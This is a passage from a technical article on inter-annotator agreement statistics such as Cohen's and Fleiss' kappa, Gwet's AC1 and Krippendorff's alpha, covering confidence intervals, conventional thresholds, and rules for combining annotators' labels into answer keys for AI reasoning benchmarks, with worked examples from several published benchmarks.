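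Each coefficient's values need their own interpretation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values are not comparable, so verbal grades devised for kappa do not apply to AC1. The choice of coefficient can easily change the grade. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same data.

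*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark, nevertheless applies kappa's grades to AC1. For its surgery videos, a second annotator agreed with 83% of the quality-control decisions, and AC1 was 0.782. If there were only two possible decisions, Fleiss' kappa for the same data would be about 0.2.

No single coefficient has been shown to be best for every purpose. If a benchmark paper publishes how many items received each combination of labels, readers can calculate the coefficient they prefer. For three annotators and two labels, those counts are only four numbers, which are enough to calculate Fleiss' kappa, S, AC1 and the agreement on each label.

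### When annotators use labels at different rates

In work on agreement, *bias* means that annotators differ in how often they use each label, as when one is stricter than another. It affects Cohen's kappa but not Fleiss'.

Di Eugenio and Glass show that the choice of formula can decide whether a dataset passes an agreement threshold. In their example, two annotators label 150 uses of "okay" as either accepting a proposal or merely acknowledging it. They agree on 125, and in the other 25 the first annotator always chooses "accept" and the second "acknowledge". Cohen's kappa is 0.6724, while Fleiss' formula, which pools the two annotators' labels, gives 0.6632. Computational linguists had adopted 0.67 as the lowest value that supported even tentative conclusions, so the labels pass only with Cohen's formula.

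If the annotators instead disagree in both directions, 15 times one way and 10 times the other, Cohen's kappa drops to about the pooled value, even though they agree on as many cases as before and use each label at more similar rates. This is the second paradox that Feinstein and Cicchetti described.

Di Eugenio and Glass still prefer Cohen's kappa for most work on dialogue, because annotators in such projects have different habits and because it uses the record of who chose what, which Fleiss' table of counts doesn't keep. If one annotator always says "accept" where another says "acknowledge", the guidelines probably need a clearer rule. Following Byrt, Bishop and Carlin (1993), they recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, the pooled version and twice the observed agreement minus 1. In another of their examples, two annotators agree on 65 of 100 cases and all 35 disagreements go the same way,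 which gives values of 0.418, 0.27 and 0.30. The gap between the first two values indicates bias, and a gap between the last two would indicate skewed labels.

### How precise a kappa is

A kappa from a sample of items is an estimate, and another sample from the same benchmark would give a different value. The *bootstrap* is a simple way to estimate how much kappa varies between samples. From a sample of 200 solutions, you draw 200 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. You keep each solution's labels together and recalculate both observed and chance agreement to get a new kappa. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappas form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

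The width of the interval depends on the number of items and on how many carry the rare label. In both rows of this invented example, two annotators label 200 solutions and agree on 180. The intervals use Gwet's standard error, the one that performed well in the 2020 simulations.

| Both "sound" | Both "flawed" | Disputed | Fleiss' kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
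| 170 | 10 | 20 | 0.44 | 0.24 to 0.65 |

The second interval is more than twice as wide. Over half of its variance comes from the ten solutions both annotators marked as flawed, because each has a large effect on kappa and their number would vary a lot between samples. With 800 solutions in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.34 to 0.55. Intervals this wide may cover several of the verbal grades that papers attach to kappa.

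A bootstrap interval can be misleading when one label is very rare. In the skewed set of ten solutions, none was unanimously flawed, so no bootstrap sample can contain a unanimously flawed solution. Kappa is therefore negative in every sample except the roughly 3% with no disputed solutions, where it is undefined. The resulting interval, about −0.25 to −0.03, looks precise but leaves out the main source of uncertainty, which is how often unanimously flawed solutions occur. Replacing one unanimously sound solution with a unanimously flawed one would keep observed agreement at 0.80 and raise kappa to 0.38.

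*Analysis of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability Data*, a chapter from a handbook on agreement, points out that two kappas are dependent if they share items or annotators, so a standard t-test does not apply when comparing them. For example, a team might try old and new guidelines on the same problems. The team can then bootstrap the difference between the kappas instead, using the same draw of problems for both sets of labels each time.

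### How the choice of items changes the result

When a project measures agreement on only part of its data, kappa depends on which part it chooses, and even easy items can lower it. In the next example, two annotators label 100 easy solutions, nearly all sound, and 100 hard ones, half of them flawed.

| Solutions | Both "sound" | Both "flawed" | Disputed | Observed agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
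| Easy | 95 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Hard | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| All 200 | 135 | 41 | 24 | 0.88 | 0.69 |

The easy solutions have higher observed agreement but much lower kappa, because flaws are rare among them. Combining the two batches gives a higher kappa than either has alone, because part of the agreement now reflects the broad difference between easy solutions, which are mostly sound, and hard ones, which often aren't. A project could therefore raise its kappa by checking a more varied set of items, without improving any label.

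The *SPOT* corpus (Berriche, Nouri and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter in practice. It contains 43,305 French Facebook comments, labelled according to whether each one challenged or interrupted the discussion. It isn't a reasoning benchmark, but its agreement check is unusually well reported. One person labelled the whole corpus, and two other trained annotators independently labelled 500 of the comments. Across all three annotators, observed agreement on those 500 comments was 0.907 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.80, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.86 from 500 bootstrap samples.

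The 500 comments were not typical of the corpus, however. The published agreement and kappa imply that about 39% of the labels in the check were positive, compared with only 9.9% of comments in the full corpus. The check took at most five comments from any post to cover a variety of discussions. This gave posts with few comments more weight than they have in the corpus, which may explain some of the difference.

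If annotators agreed as often on comments with the full corpus's mix of labels as they did on the 500 comments, kappa would be about 0.48. This does not correct the published figure, because agreement might well be higher on the full corpus, where more comments are clear negatives, and kappa would then be higher too. The bootstrap interval does not cover this uncertainty, because resampling the same 500 comments only shows how kappa varies for data like them.

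The random sample that Hayes and Krippendorff ask for avoids this problem, but if flaws are rare, it may contain too few of them for a useful estimate. A project can instead include extra items that a first annotator or a model has flagged, and weight the items so that the flagged and unflagged groups each count in proportion to their share of the full dataset. The project must apply these weights to both observed agreement and the label shares, or kappa will still describe the sample instead of the benchmark.

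## What the conventional thresholds mean

Many papers describe their kappa with a word, often "substantial", because a figure like 0.62 means little to most readers. The words come from a few published scales, which set different cutoffs for good agreement. Estimating how many wrong labels a kappa implies gives a more concrete interpretation, but it requires assumptions about how annotators make mistakes.

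### Where the scales come from

*The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), a paper on medical statistics, is the source of the best-known scale for kappa. Landis and Koch tested their methods for measuring agreement on data from neurologists who had sorted patients into four classes by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. To describe the results consistently, Landis and Koch named six ranges of kappa: poor (below 0), slight (0 to 0.20), fair (0.21 to 0.40), moderate (0.41 to 0.60), substantial (0.61 to 0.80) and almost perfect (0.81 to 1). They called these divisions arbitrary and offered them as an aid to discussing that one example. They had no evidence that labels with a kappa of 0.61 are good enough for any particular use.

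The ranges have small gaps, so a kappa of 0.605 is neither "moderate" nor "substantial". Gwet points out these gaps in AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a handbook chapter on interpreting agreement, and closes them by starting each range where the previous one ends.

In a 1981 textbook, Joseph Fleiss proposed a coarser scale that rates values below 0.40 as poor, values above 0.75 as excellent, and those between as "fair to good". In an earlier edition of the AgreeStat chapter, Gwet objects that the middle range is too wide to be useful, since many people would accept a coefficient of 0.75 but very few would accept 0.40. Douglas Altman's 1991 scale keeps most of Landis and Koch's boundaries, but merges their "slight" range into "poor" and renames their top two ranges "good" and "very good".

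Klaus Krippendorff set a higher bar for content analysis, in which researchers label texts or broadcasts in order to study them. He recommended relying on data only if alpha was at least 0.80. Values from 0.667 to 0.80 could support tentative conclusions, and anything lower was unreliable. According to Klie and colleagues, he later called 0.80 the absolute minimum and said that 0.90 would be better. The original argument for the 0.80 threshold, from 1980, was that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tend to be insignificant when reliability is lower.

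Labelling errors weaken correlations steadily as reliability falls, with no sudden change at 0.80. A standard formula gives the observed correlation as the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.30 and both reliabilities are 0.80, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.24, and they need about 67 items for a correlation of that size to be significant at the 5% level. If both reliabilities are 0.667, they will observe about 0.20 and need about 96 items. A large enough sample can therefore make up for less reliable labels.

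*Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) brought Krippendorff's cut-offs into computational linguistics along with kappa. Krippendorff had written about alpha, not kappa, but this makes little difference in large samples. The change of purpose matters more, because a cut-off that suits one use may not suit another. Content analysts wanted to correlate variables, while computational linguists mainly used labels to train and test programs.

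Mary McHugh proposed another strict scale in 2012, for health research. She considered Landis and Koch's ranges, which her article attributes to Cohen, too lenient because they imply that a kappa of 0.41 might be acceptable. On her scale, 0.40 to 0.59 is "weak", 0.60 to 0.79 is "moderate", 0.80 to 0.90 is "strong", and only values above 0.90 are "almost perfect". James describes McHugh's scale as a refinement of Landis and Koch's, and adds that none of these thresholds is universally accepted.

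| Scale | Nearest boundaries | Grade for a kappa of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Landis and Koch (1977) | 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| Fleiss (1981) | 0.40 to 0.75 | Fair to good |
| Altman (1991) | 0.61 to 0.80 | Good |
| Krippendorff (1980, 2004) | Below 0.667 | Too low even for tentative conclusions |
| McHugh (2012) | 0.60 to 0.79 | Moderate |

### What a kappa implies about error

A simple model links kappa to accuracy. Suppose two annotators mark solutions as sound or flawed, and exactly half of the solutions are flawed. Each annotator is right with probability $a$ on every solution, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and chance agreement is one half:

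$$\kappa = \frac{a^2 + (1-a)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}} = (2a-1)^2, \qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

The same result holds for three or more equally accurate annotators, because every pair has the same expected agreement. If there are $k$ equally common labels, and mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, the formula becomes

$$\kappa = \left(\frac{ka-1}{k-1}\right)^2$$

| Kappa | What begins here | Implied accuracy, two labels | Implied accuracy, five labels |
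|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | "Moderate" (Landis and Koch) | 82% | 71% |
| 0.61 | "Substantial" (Landis and Koch) | 89% | 82% |
| 0.667 | Tentative conclusions (Krippendorff) | 91% | 85% |
| 0.75 | "Excellent" (Fleiss) | 93% | 89% |
| 0.81 | "Almost perfect" (Landis and Koch) | 95% | 92% |

When there are two possible labels, annotators who barely reach "substantial" agreement each get about one solution in nine wrong. If a project published one such annotator's labels unchecked, a model that judged every solution correctly would score about 89%. At the threshold for "almost perfect" agreement, each annotator still gets about one in twenty wrong. Most projects combine several people's labels, which usually removes some of these errors.

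The number of labels affects kappa because random mistakes are less likely to coincide when there are more ways to be wrong. Roger Bakeman and colleagues calculated in 1997 that the expected kappa for observers who are 85% accurate is 0.49 with two equally common labels, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. The formula above gives the same values. On Landis and Koch's scale, these equally accurate observers would go from "moderate" to "substantial" just because the task had more labels.

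Klie and colleagues criticise papers that apply Landis and Koch's ranges to more than two labels, arguing that the ranges assume two. That assumption isn't quite right, since the neurologists' data had four classes, but the criticism is fair to the extent that the scale makes no allowance for the number of labels.

McHugh's article converts kappa into accuracy differently. It squares kappa, by analogy with the squared correlation coefficient, and treats the result as the share of the data that is reliable. A kappa of 0.62 would then mean that only 38% of the data is reliable, while the model above implies that each annotator gets 89% of two-way labels right.

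Squaring kappa appears to be a mistake, because it counts the annotators' errors twice. In the two-label model, the correlation between an annotator's labels and the truth is $2a-1$, and kappa is already the square of that correlation.

The accuracy figures in the table depend on assumptions that real projects often break, such as balanced labels. If only a tenth of solutions are flawed, a kappa of 0.61 implies that annotators are right about 95% of the time instead of 89%, although around a third of their "flawed" labels would still be wrong.

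Another assumption is that annotators are equally skilled, which is often false when experts work with junior annotators. With two equally common labels and accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, kappa is $(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$. A kappa of 0.61 could come from two people who are each 89% accurate, or from an expert at 99% and a novice at 81%.

A third annotator lets us tell these cases apart. Suppose the kappas are 0.70 between A and B, 0.62 between A and C, and 0.50 between B and C. Multiplying A's two kappas and dividing by the third gives $(2a_A-1)^2 = 0.70 \times 0.62 / 0.50 = 0.87$, so A is about 97% accurate. The same method gives 88% for B and 83% for C. A single kappa for all three would hide these differences, which is a good reason to publish the value for each pair.

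Independence is the hardest assumption to defend, because some problems are harder than others. Suppose annotators are always right on 80% of solutions and guess at random between two labels on the rest. Their kappa is 0.80, which the formula converts to 95% accuracy, but they are right only 90% of the time. Their mistakes all fall within the same difficult 20% of solutions, so they often make the same mistake by chance.

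Shared misunderstandings distort the estimate more. If two annotators give the same wrong verdict on a tenth of the solutions, and are independently 95% accurate on the others, kappa is 0.83. The formula implies an accuracy of 96%, but their true accuracy is about 86%. So when labels are balanced and annotators are similarly skilled, the accuracies in the table are better read as optimistic estimates.

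### How benchmark papers use the grades

Most papers that report agreement don't explain how they judged it. Klie and colleagues found that 52% gave a value without comment, and 27% described the value in their own words, such as "high" or "fair". These descriptions were often only weakly related to the values, and some papers called values below 0.3 "reasonable". Only 16% cited a published range, and 5% compared their agreement with earlier studies.

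None of the publications that Klie and colleagues examined gave a confidence interval for agreement, a serious omission because many of the samples were small. Of 91 agreement values computed on only part of a dataset, about half were based on 200 items or fewer, and 28% on 100 or fewer. Klie and colleagues suggest at least 500 items as a rule of thumb for estimating an agreement of about 0.80 to within 0.05. They also found that most of the published alphas were below 0.67, so most of those datasets would fail a strict reading of Krippendorff's rule.

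Three recent reasoning benchmarks grade their agreement, with varying justification. CodeRQ-Bench, the coding benchmark by Li and colleagues, reports Fleiss' kappas of 0.91 and 0.95 and calls them "almost perfect agreement", citing Landis and Koch. Three experts labelled 139 chains of reasoning about summarising code and 252 about finding bugs, and the kappas measure their agreement before they discussed their disagreements.

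The experts had to settle disagreements in 6 cases (4.32%) in one set and 9 (3.57%) in the other. These counts, together with the published numbers of correct and incorrect chains, reproduce both kappas. Gwet's standard error gives the lower kappa a 95% interval of roughly 0.83 to 0.98, so its grade would hold after a reasonable allowance for sampling error. The kappas cover only 391 of the benchmark's 732 items, because Li and colleagues took the other 341 from earlier datasets.

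The agreement grade for MedicalAgentsBench is less secure. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2025) selected 862 difficult medical questions from eight existing datasets for *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning*. To check that hard questions needed more reasoning, four medical students rated the reasoning depth of 180 questions, 20 from each of nine subsets, on a five-level scale. Shao and colleagues call the overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 "substantial" and conclude that the depth distinctions are reproducible rather than subjective.

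Kappa varies a lot between subsets: it is 0.73 for questions from MedQA, 0.42 for one part of MedXpertQA and 0.11 for MedBullets. On Landis and Koch's scale, four subsets are "substantial", four are "moderate" and one is "slight". The nine values average 0.55, which is lower than the overall figure, probably because the overall sample mixes simple recall questions with complex cases, which annotators can tell apart even when they disagree about finer distinctions.

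With 20 questions per subset, the individual values are also very uncertain. The kappa of 0.11 for MedBullets may partly reflect a lack of variety in difficulty, since Shao and colleagues describe its questions as demanding even before they selected the hard ones. If most ratings are 4 or 5, chance agreement is high, which lowers kappa. Because the rating levels are ordered, a weighted coefficient might also be noticeably higher.

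The kappa of 0.62 also measures agreement on how much reasoning a question needs, not on whether its reference answer is correct. The students checked the answers in a separate review, which led Shao and colleagues to remove 21 questions, including five with wrong answers. They don't report a kappa for that review.

*LaoBench* (Gao, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a Lao-language benchmark, by contrast understates its agreement. Three annotators independently chose the correct answer to 500 sampled items, and the paper describes their Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 as "substantial" consistency. Landis and Koch would have called it "almost perfect", Fleiss "excellent" and McHugh "strong".

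LaoBench's multiple-choice questions have four options, so if the correct options were equally common, a kappa of 0.87 would imply annotator accuracy of about 95%. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues had three native-speaking experts answer questions without outside tools, and their average accuracy ranged from 97% to nearly 100% across subjects. Independent mistakes at those rates would give a kappa of at least 0.93. The two checks may have used different people or questions, so the difference need not be an error. The experts' accuracy is still more informative about correctness than the kappa is, provided that the answer key is right.

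### The dispute over fixed cut-offs

Fixed grades are useful in practice. Gwet considers them essential for explaining reliability results to a wide audience, and doing without them can be worse, as the papers that called 0.3 "reasonable" show. A shared scale also makes it harder for a team to decide what counts as good after seeing its own result. But this only works if everyone uses the same scale, and a team with a kappa of 0.62 can currently call it "substantial" or "moderate" and leave out Krippendorff's stricter threshold.

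Artstein and Poesio prefer a cut-off of about 0.80, which Klie and colleagues attribute to the pair's experience that datasets with lower agreement tend to be unreliable. In 2002, Matthew Lombard and colleagues similarly treated values above 0.90 as nearly always acceptable, above 0.80 as acceptable in most situations and above 0.70 as enough for some exploratory work. Experience of this kind is better evidence than an arbitrary division, but it comes mostly from linguistics and communication research. Bakeman and colleagues rejected a single threshold, writing that "no one value of kappa can be regarded as universally acceptable".

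#### Grading with the uncertainty included

Gwet worries less about which scale researchers choose than about how they apply it. A kappa of 0.50 may be good evidence of moderate agreement in a study with 25 items, three annotators and four labels, but it isn't significantly different from zero in one with ten items, two annotators and two labels. Gwet also simulated annotators who labelled entirely at random, and found that the usual method could grade even their agreement as "excellent".

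In Gwet's alternative, researchers use the standard error to calculate how likely the true coefficient is to lie in each range of the scale. They then add up these probabilities from the top range downwards, and the grade is the first range at which the total exceeds 95%.

The ten-solution example has a kappa of 0.59, which is conventionally "moderate". Its standard error is about 0.21, so the probability that the true value is at least "moderate" is only about 82%. Gwet's method would grade it "fair", the highest grade that the true value has more than a 95% probability of reaching. A kappa of 0.80 from 200 balanced solutions, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.88, would still be graded "substantial".

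*A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen's Kappa* (He, Baker and colleagues) estimates how often a sample passes a threshold that the full dataset would fail. The authors simulated two annotators using two labels and drew 100,000 samples for each combination of sample size and true kappa. The table shows how often the sample's kappa exceeded 0.70.

| True kappa | 60 items | 100 items | 200 items |
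|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 27.4% | 23.5% | 16.4% |
| 0.60 | 13.9% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |

Other researchers had used similar simulations to argue against relying on kappa for samples of fewer than several hundred items. He and colleagues think this is too strict, because it treats a true value of 0.69 as being as bad as 0.30. They suggest allowing a margin, so a project that needs a true kappa of at least 0.60 can require 0.70 in a sample of 200. Their simulated labels were roughly balanced, though, and a project with rare labels would need a larger sample.

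#### When disagreement follows a pattern

In 2008, Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta raised a different objection, which a larger sample does not resolve. They trained a machine-learning program on simulated labels with known errors. The program performed well despite random errors, even at low reliability. But when the errors followed a pattern, such as an annotator overusing one label, the program learned the pattern too. Its test scores then overstated its real performance, and this could happen even when agreement was 0.80.

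A benchmark can have the same problem without any training. Suppose half of 1,000 solutions are flawed. Annotator A makes no mistakes, while annotator B marks 80 flawed solutions as correct because B never notices a missing case in a proof. They agree on 92% of solutions, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.84, which meets nearly every published threshold. If the project uses B's labels as its answer key, a perfect model scores 92%, and a model that makes the same 80 mistakes as B scores 100%.

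Random errors at the same kappa would do less harm. Each annotator would be about 96% accurate, the perfect model would score about 96%, and the model with the blind spot about 88%. Both scores would be too low, but the better model would still score higher. Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommended that researchers look for patterns in the disagreements, whatever the coefficient is. In the example, anyone who read the 80 disputed solutions would soon see that they all have the same kind of flaw.

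#### Comparison with a replication

Annotators may never reach a kappa of 0.80 on some tasks, however carefully they work. Ka Wong, Praveen Paritosh and Lora Aroyo argued in 2021 that fixed thresholds are unreasonable for subjective tasks, especially when annotators come from varied backgrounds. They proposed comparing agreement with that of a replication instead. A second group of annotators labels the same items, and the researchers calculate agreement within each group and between the groups.

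*Cross-replication reliability* measures agreement between groups of annotators. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement between members of different groups to the disagreement expected by chance. To allow for noise within the groups, researchers can divide it by the square root of the product of the two groups' internal reliabilities.

One team's kappa doesn't show whether another team would interpret the scale the same way. Suppose two teams rate how much reasoning a set of questions needs, and each has an internal kappa of 0.62. If agreement between the teams is 0.60, the adjusted value is 0.97, so the teams interpret the scale in almost the same way and most of the disagreement is between individuals. If that agreement is only 0.40, the adjusted value is 0.65, and the teams interpret the guidelines differently.

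The drawbacks are that a project has to pay for a second round of labelling, and that the comparison doesn't determine how much agreement is enough. Two teams can closely match each other's labels and still share the same mistakes, or produce an answer key that is too noisy to rank models.

#### The cost of a wrong conclusion

Krippendorff argued that the required reliability should depend on how serious the consequences of drawing a wrong conclusion from the data would be, although his cut-offs are often treated as universal. Artstein and Poesio likewise say that the necessary level of agreement depends on the purposes of the study.

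Random errors in a benchmark's answer key shrink the difference between two models' scores. If the key uses two labels and each is right with probability $a$, the difference is multiplied by $2a-1$. When the key comes from a single annotator and the earlier assumptions hold, this factor is the square root of kappa. Suppose one model judges 90% of solutions correctly and another 85%. With a kappa of 0.62, they will score about 81.5% and 77.6%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 3.9. With a kappa of 0.81, it falls to 4.5 points.

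The benchmark needs about $1/\kappa$ times as many items to detect the smaller gap as reliably, which is 1.6 times as many at a kappa of 0.62 and 1.2 times at 0.81. That may be manageable when models are 10 points apart and the errors are random. The same kappa may be far too low when the leading models are one point apart, or when the benchmark will help decide whether a system is safe to use in medicine.

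## From separate labels to one answer key

Kappa measures how well individual annotators agree, but most benchmarks combine several people's labels into a single published label for each item. The combined label can be far more accurate than one person's, or no more accurate, depending on the combining rule and whether annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose half of a set of solutions are flawed, annotators make mistakes independently, and each is right 89% of the time, the accuracy that a kappa of 0.61 implies. The common rules for combining their labels then give these results.

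| Rule | Solutions kept | Correct labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator labels each solution | 100% | 89.0% |
| Majority of three annotators | 100% | 96.6% |
| Two annotators, and a senior person who is 97% accurate settles disputes | 100% | 98.2% |
| "Flawed" if any of three annotators says so | 100% | 85.2% |
| Keep a solution only if all three annotators agree | 70.6% | 99.8% |

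Discussion to consensus is missing from the table because its effect depends on who persuades whom.

### Majority vote

A majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two are:

$$0.89^3 + 3 \times 0.89^2 \times 0.11 = 0.966$$

The vote cuts the error rate from 11% to 3.4%, and a vote of five would cut it to 1.1%. But if the three annotators make all the same errors, the majority is still only 89% accurate, and kappa is 1 because they never disagree.

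Real annotators fall somewhere in between, partly because they find the same items hard. If three annotators all know the correct label for the same 80% of solutions and guess between two labels on the rest, each is 90% accurate. Voting doesn't improve on that, because the majority of three guesses is also right only half the time.

When annotators differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator. If an expert who is 99% accurate votes with two novices who are each 81% accurate, the majority is right 96.1% of the time. The project would do better to publish the expert's labels, because the novices overrule the expert's correct labels more often than they fix the expert's mistakes.

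With more than two labels, there may be no majority. Suppose there are five equally common labels, annotators are 82% accurate, and their mistakes fall evenly on the wrong labels. Three annotators will then give three different labels to about 6% of items, and about 97.5% of the majority labels on the other items will be correct. Marking the first wrong step of a long solution allows many more labels, so annotators are less likely to make the same mistake but more likely to give three different labels.

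### The reliability of a combined label

Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that projects which publish combined labels measure the wrong thing when they report only agreement between individuals. Their alternative, *k-rater reliability*, is the chance-corrected agreement between two sets of combined labels, each made from *k* people's labels. The most direct way to measure it is to run the annotation twice with different people, combine the labels within each run, and calculate an ordinary coefficient, such as alpha, between the two combined sets.

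Wong and Paritosh did this for WordSim-353, a benchmark of 353 word pairs whose similarity people rate on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers who use it rely only on the mean of 13 people's ratings. Wong and Paritosh collected 13 new ratings for every pair, twice. Alpha between single ratings from the two runs was 0.574, too low for even tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's rule. Alpha between the 13-person means was 0.940.

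Few projects can pay for a second run. The Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910, instead predicts the reliability $R_k$ of an average of $k$ ratings from the reliability $R_1$ of a single one:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

If reliability is 0.61 for one annotator, it is 1.83/2.22 = 0.82 for the average of three. Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on one of their WordSim runs. It closely predicted the reliability of averages of up to 13 ratings from only two ratings per pair.

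The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable, that their errors are independent, and that the project averages numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent formula for majority votes. With two labels, the 0.82 therefore describes the reliability of the share of the three annotators who call a solution flawed, and only approximates the reliability of their majority verdict.

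If annotators are each 89% accurate and make independent mistakes, the majority verdict of a panel of three would be 96.6% accurate. Two separate panels would then reach the same verdict on 93.5% of solutions. With balanced labels, the kappa between their verdicts would be 0.87.

| Annotators per solution | Spearman–Brown reliability of the average | Kappa between two panels' majority verdicts | Accuracy of the majority |
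|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 89.0% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 98.9% |

These figures are too optimistic if mistakes cluster on hard items. For the annotators who guess on a fifth of the solutions, individual kappa is 0.80 and the formula predicts 0.92 for a panel of three. But kappa between the majority verdicts of two such panels would still be only 0.80, because voting doesn't make guesses more consistent.

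Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both numbers, since agreement between individuals describes the labelling process and k-rater reliability describes the published data. They leave open whether Landis and Koch's grades should apply to combined labels. Applying them calls for care because, by the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten annotators with an individual reliability of 0.30 would have a reliability of 0.81. A project could therefore go from "fair" to "almost perfect" without improving its guidelines.

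### Discussion to consensus

An annotator who is alone in finding a real error will be outvoted. In the ten-solution example, only annotator C marked solution 4 as flawed, so it would pass as sound under a majority vote. If the three discuss it, C can point to the faulty step, and A and B may quickly see that C is right. This is a big advantage for reasoning tasks, where an error is often much easier to confirm than to find. Discussion also lets the project keep every item on which the annotators reach consensus.

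The drawback is that a confident or senior annotator may talk the others into a mistake. Keeping the original labels and everyone's reasons would at least make this visible.

*ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark of models' ability to check solutions step by step, combines discussion with relabelling. Its annotators label a random subset of solutions more than once, and those with large discrepancies go back for new labels. Annotators also discuss difficult cases in regular meetings. The guidelines are updated as new edge cases come up, so a dispute about one solution can improve the labels on others.

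### A senior person's decision

If two annotators are each 89% accurate, they will disagree on 19.6% of solutions, so an adjudicator needs to read only about a fifth of the data. An equally accurate adjudicator who judges independently produces the same 96.6% accuracy as a majority vote of three annotators, because the adjudicator casts the deciding vote. An adjudicator who is 97% accurate raises it to 98.2%.

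Most of the remaining errors never reach the adjudicator. Both annotators are wrong on 1.2% of solutions, and because there are only two labels, they agree on the wrong one. The adjudicator's own mistakes add another 0.6%. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, more errors will bypass the adjudicator, however good the adjudicator is.

A report of adjudicated labels should also include the agreement between annotators before adjudication. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting AI systems that draw on retrieved documents, reports this figure. Two annotators coded each paper, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. Before that step, agreement was 89.8% with a kappa of 0.87 for the survey's main group of fields. Another 15 fields, which held free text, had a nominal kappa of 1.00, but according to the survey, this reflects text entered by consensus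 and is not an independent estimate of reliability.

### The most severe label wins

Some projects adopt the most severe label that any annotator gives. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, was screened for defects this way. If three annotators are each 89% accurate, all three will miss the flaw in only about one in 750 flawed solutions, but 29.5% of sound solutions will draw a wrong objection from at least one of them.

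For an answer key with balanced labels, the severest-label rule is worse than using a single annotator. It makes more sense for screening questions, where a false alarm removes a usable question but doesn't put a wrong label in the key. It also works well if annotators often miss flaws but rarely imagine them. If each annotator finds 80% of flaws and never objects to a sound solution, a majority of three finds 89.6% of flaws and the severest-label rule finds 99.2%.

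### Dropping disputed items

A project that keeps only unanimous items gets very accurate labels if mistakes are independent, but the items it discards are mostly hard ones. Suppose three annotators are each 98% accurate on easy solutions, which make up four-fifths of the data, and 75% accurate on the rest. They will all agree on 94% of the easy solutions but only 44% of the hard ones, so the share of hard solutions falls from 20% to about 10%. If two models do equally well on the easy solutions and are 20 points apart on the hard ones, the gap between their overall scores shrinks from 4 points to about 2.

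Filtering also guarantees high agreement. If the project drops solutions 4, 6 and 8 from the ten-solution example, the other seven have a kappa of 1, although nobody has changed a label. Kappa is therefore informative only if the project calculates it before removing anything.

Oschatz, Sältzer and Stier (2023) tested the effect of such filtering in *Establishing standards for human-annotated samples applied in supervised machine learning*. They simulated five annotators who decided whether a concept was present in each of 1,000 documents. They then trained a simple program on some of the labels and tested it on others. Because the data were simulated, they could compare the program's score against the annotators' labels with its score against the correct ones.

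Keeping only unanimous documents made the program look better than it was. The error was largest when reliability was low and the annotators had the same biases. At an alpha of 0.4, the apparent F1 score was 0.15 to 0.20 too high on average. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Using a majority vote, or one annotator per document, slightly understated performance. All these errors shrank towards zero as alpha rose.

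Oschatz and colleagues think the likely reason is that only simple cases remain after filtering. If so, a benchmark that drops disputed items would overstate models' performance in the same way, even if nobody trains on its labels.

### Three rules in sequence: LSR-Ben

LSR-Ben, Sun and colleagues' benchmark of solutions to science and logic problems, combines discussion, voting and removal. Its science annotators had a bachelor's degree in the relevant subject. For the logic problems, a professional annotation company recruited people with bachelor's degrees. All annotators had to pass a competency test and complete training.

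Three annotators separately looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they found one, they classified the error as false background knowledge, a contradiction of facts in the problem, a miscalculation, an invalid inference or something else. They also explained why the step was wrong. Annotators could skip a solution if they didn't know the subject well enough.

If the three annotators did not fully agree, each saw the others' labels and reasons, and either accepted another label or wrote a rebuttal. If they still disagreed, they read the rebuttals in a second round and decided whether to change their labels. Sun and colleagues then kept the solutions on which at least two annotators agreed and discarded the rest.

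They also discarded solutions with a wrong final answer in which the annotators had found no error. Either the annotators had missed an error or the reference answer was wrong, so removing these solutions was sensible. This check can't catch missed errors in solutions that reach the right answer.

Together, these rules removed about 15% of solutions. Zheng and colleagues, whose ProcessBench uses the same task for mathematics, discarded about 30%. They handled disagreements by adding annotators until three gave the same answer. If two annotators choose step 4 and one insists on step 7, LSR-Ben publishes step 4, whereas ProcessBench needs at least one more person to choose it. LSR-Ben's looser requirement may explain part of why it discarded fewer solutions, but the discussions or the material could also be responsible.

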